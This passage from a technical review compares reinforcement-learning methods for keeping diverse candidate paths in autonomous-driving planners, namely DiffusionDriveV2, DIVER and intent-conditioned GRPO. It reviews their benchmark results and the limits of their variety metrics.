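Zou and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded traffic scenes. NAVSIM's driving score is a combined score for progress, time to collision and comfort, multiplied by terms for avoiding at-fault collisions and staying on the drivable area. Their variety score is the average distance between pairs of paths, relative to the paths' size. The table gives results for the 20 paths before the selector chooses one.

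| Planner | Variety | Score, top path | Score, top 5 | Score, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

Reward training greatly improved the weaker paths but reduced variety by 28%. With the new selector added, the driving score rose from 88.1 to 91.2. DiffusionDrive reached 89.1 when Zou and colleagues gave it the same selector, so about two of the three points came from better paths. The 91.2 was a record at the time, but *ExecDiffuser* (2026) has since reported 92.6, and *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a planner that scores 93.7.

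In shorter training runs, comparing within anchors raised the driving score from 89.2 to 90.1. The correction for collisions raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 97.7 to 98.1. Zou and colleagues don't report variety for either test, so these runs are evidence that comparing within anchors improves driving, but not that it prevents mode collapse.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately compare paths with different intents, which Zou and colleagues warn against. Their planner receives a label for one of eight intents, such as turning left or slowing down. It produces two paths for each label, and GRPO compares all 16 together. On scenes held out of reward training, a score based on human ratings rose from 7.70 to 8.21. When each group was drawn from a single intent, the score peaked at 7.99 or lower,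 then declined.

The average distance between paths under different labels fell from 6.43 to 4.17 metres, so the manoeuvres became more similar but didn't merge. Manoeuvres can therefore remain distinct under a shared comparison group, at least when each has its own label and a guaranteed share of attempts. The experiment doesn't show that shared groups are better than Zou and colleagues' arrangement, because its single-intent runs trained on only one intent per scene, whereas DiffusionDriveV2 trains on every anchor.

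### DIVER: a reward for distance

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, keep the paths in one group and add a reward for being far apart. For $M$ paths, usually six, it is

$$r_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert \tau_i - \tau_j \rVert.$$

They combine it with a penalty for passing too close to obstacles. They also train the planner to match several reference paths, not just the human one.

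The formula gives one value to the whole set, which is a problem if GRPO compares the paths within that set. Suppose the average distance is 3 metres and the weight is 0.5. Every path's reward then rises by 1.5, but so does the group mean, so the advantages don't change apart from rounding. The polychromic objective avoids this by comparing whole sets with each other. DIVER's reward could work if its groups contained several sets or if each path had its own value. Song and colleagues' notation suggests that each path has its own value, but they define only the shared one.

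On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of simulated routes, DIVER scored 0.35 for variety on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. It successfully completed 21.6% of routes, compared with 16.7% for SparseDrive. Partial versions of DIVER scored 0.24 for variety with added map and traffic information and 0.29 with the reference paths, so the distance reward does not account for the whole increase.

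On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, DIVER scored 0.21 for variety, compared with 0.15 for DiffusionDrive and 0.13 for SparseDrive. This is a 40% improvement over DiffusionDrive and 61.5% over SparseDrive, though the paper gives 61.5% as the improvement over DiffusionDrive. DIVER's predicted collision rate was 0.07%, compared with 0.08% for both other planners. Its driving score on NAVSIM was 88.3, about the same as DiffusionDrive's 88.1.

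The variety score in both DIVER and DiffusionDriveV2 measures how spread out the paths are, not how many manoeuvres they contain. Suppose three of six paths end at one point and three end 10 metres away. Nine of the 15 pairs are 10 metres apart, so the average distance between pairs is 6 metres. The average is also 6 metres if five paths end at the same point and the sixth ends 18 metres away. A fast path and a slow one in the same lane also add to the score.

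### What each method must know in advance

Polychromic objectives need a rule for deciding whether two attempts differ. Counting rooms works in a grid, but Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to design for continuous control, which most robot arms require. *SPIRAL* (2026) scores sets of language model attempts without such a rule. Polychromic PPO also resets the simulator to intermediate states, which would be difficult with a physical robot.

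DiffusionDriveV2 needs a list of manoeuvres. Clustering human paths provides one without hand labelling, but a manoeuvre missing from the list has no group to protect it from being lost. Lu and colleagues write rules for their eight intents by hand and warn that the rules may miss uncommon behaviour. BMD needs no list, but its designers must choose how many codes to use.

DIVER needs only a distance measure, so it is the easiest to apply to a new task. But for an arm that reaches past an obstacle, a distance reward could favour a wider swing on the left as much as a new route on the right. *MAPLE* (2026) compares descriptions of driving behaviour instead of positions, so the difficult part becomes choosing the descriptions.

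### Kept modes or wider spread?

The driving results provide little evidence about whether modes from pretraining are kept. Imitating one human path per scene gives a planner few alternatives to lose, and much of this work aims to create alternatives. Song and colleagues compare DIVER with other planners, not with the same planner before and after reward training.

DiffusionDriveV2 allows a before-and-after comparison because it starts from DiffusionDrive's trained weights, and its variety fell. Some of that loss may be desirable. If the right-turn anchor leads into a wall, a good planner should move that path back onto the road, which brings it closer to the others. But the variety score would also fall if the planner stopped producing a safe turn. Telling these cases apart would require identifying the manoeuvres possible in each scene and checking which ones the planner can still carry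 out safely, much as mode coverage does for robots. None of the three driving papers reports such a count.

Variety among the candidates also doesn't make the car's own driving varied. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports a spread of 0.571 among DiffusionDrive's 20 candidates, but only 0.037 for the path finally selected. The other manoeuvres help only if the selector switches to one of them when the usual choice becomes unsafe.
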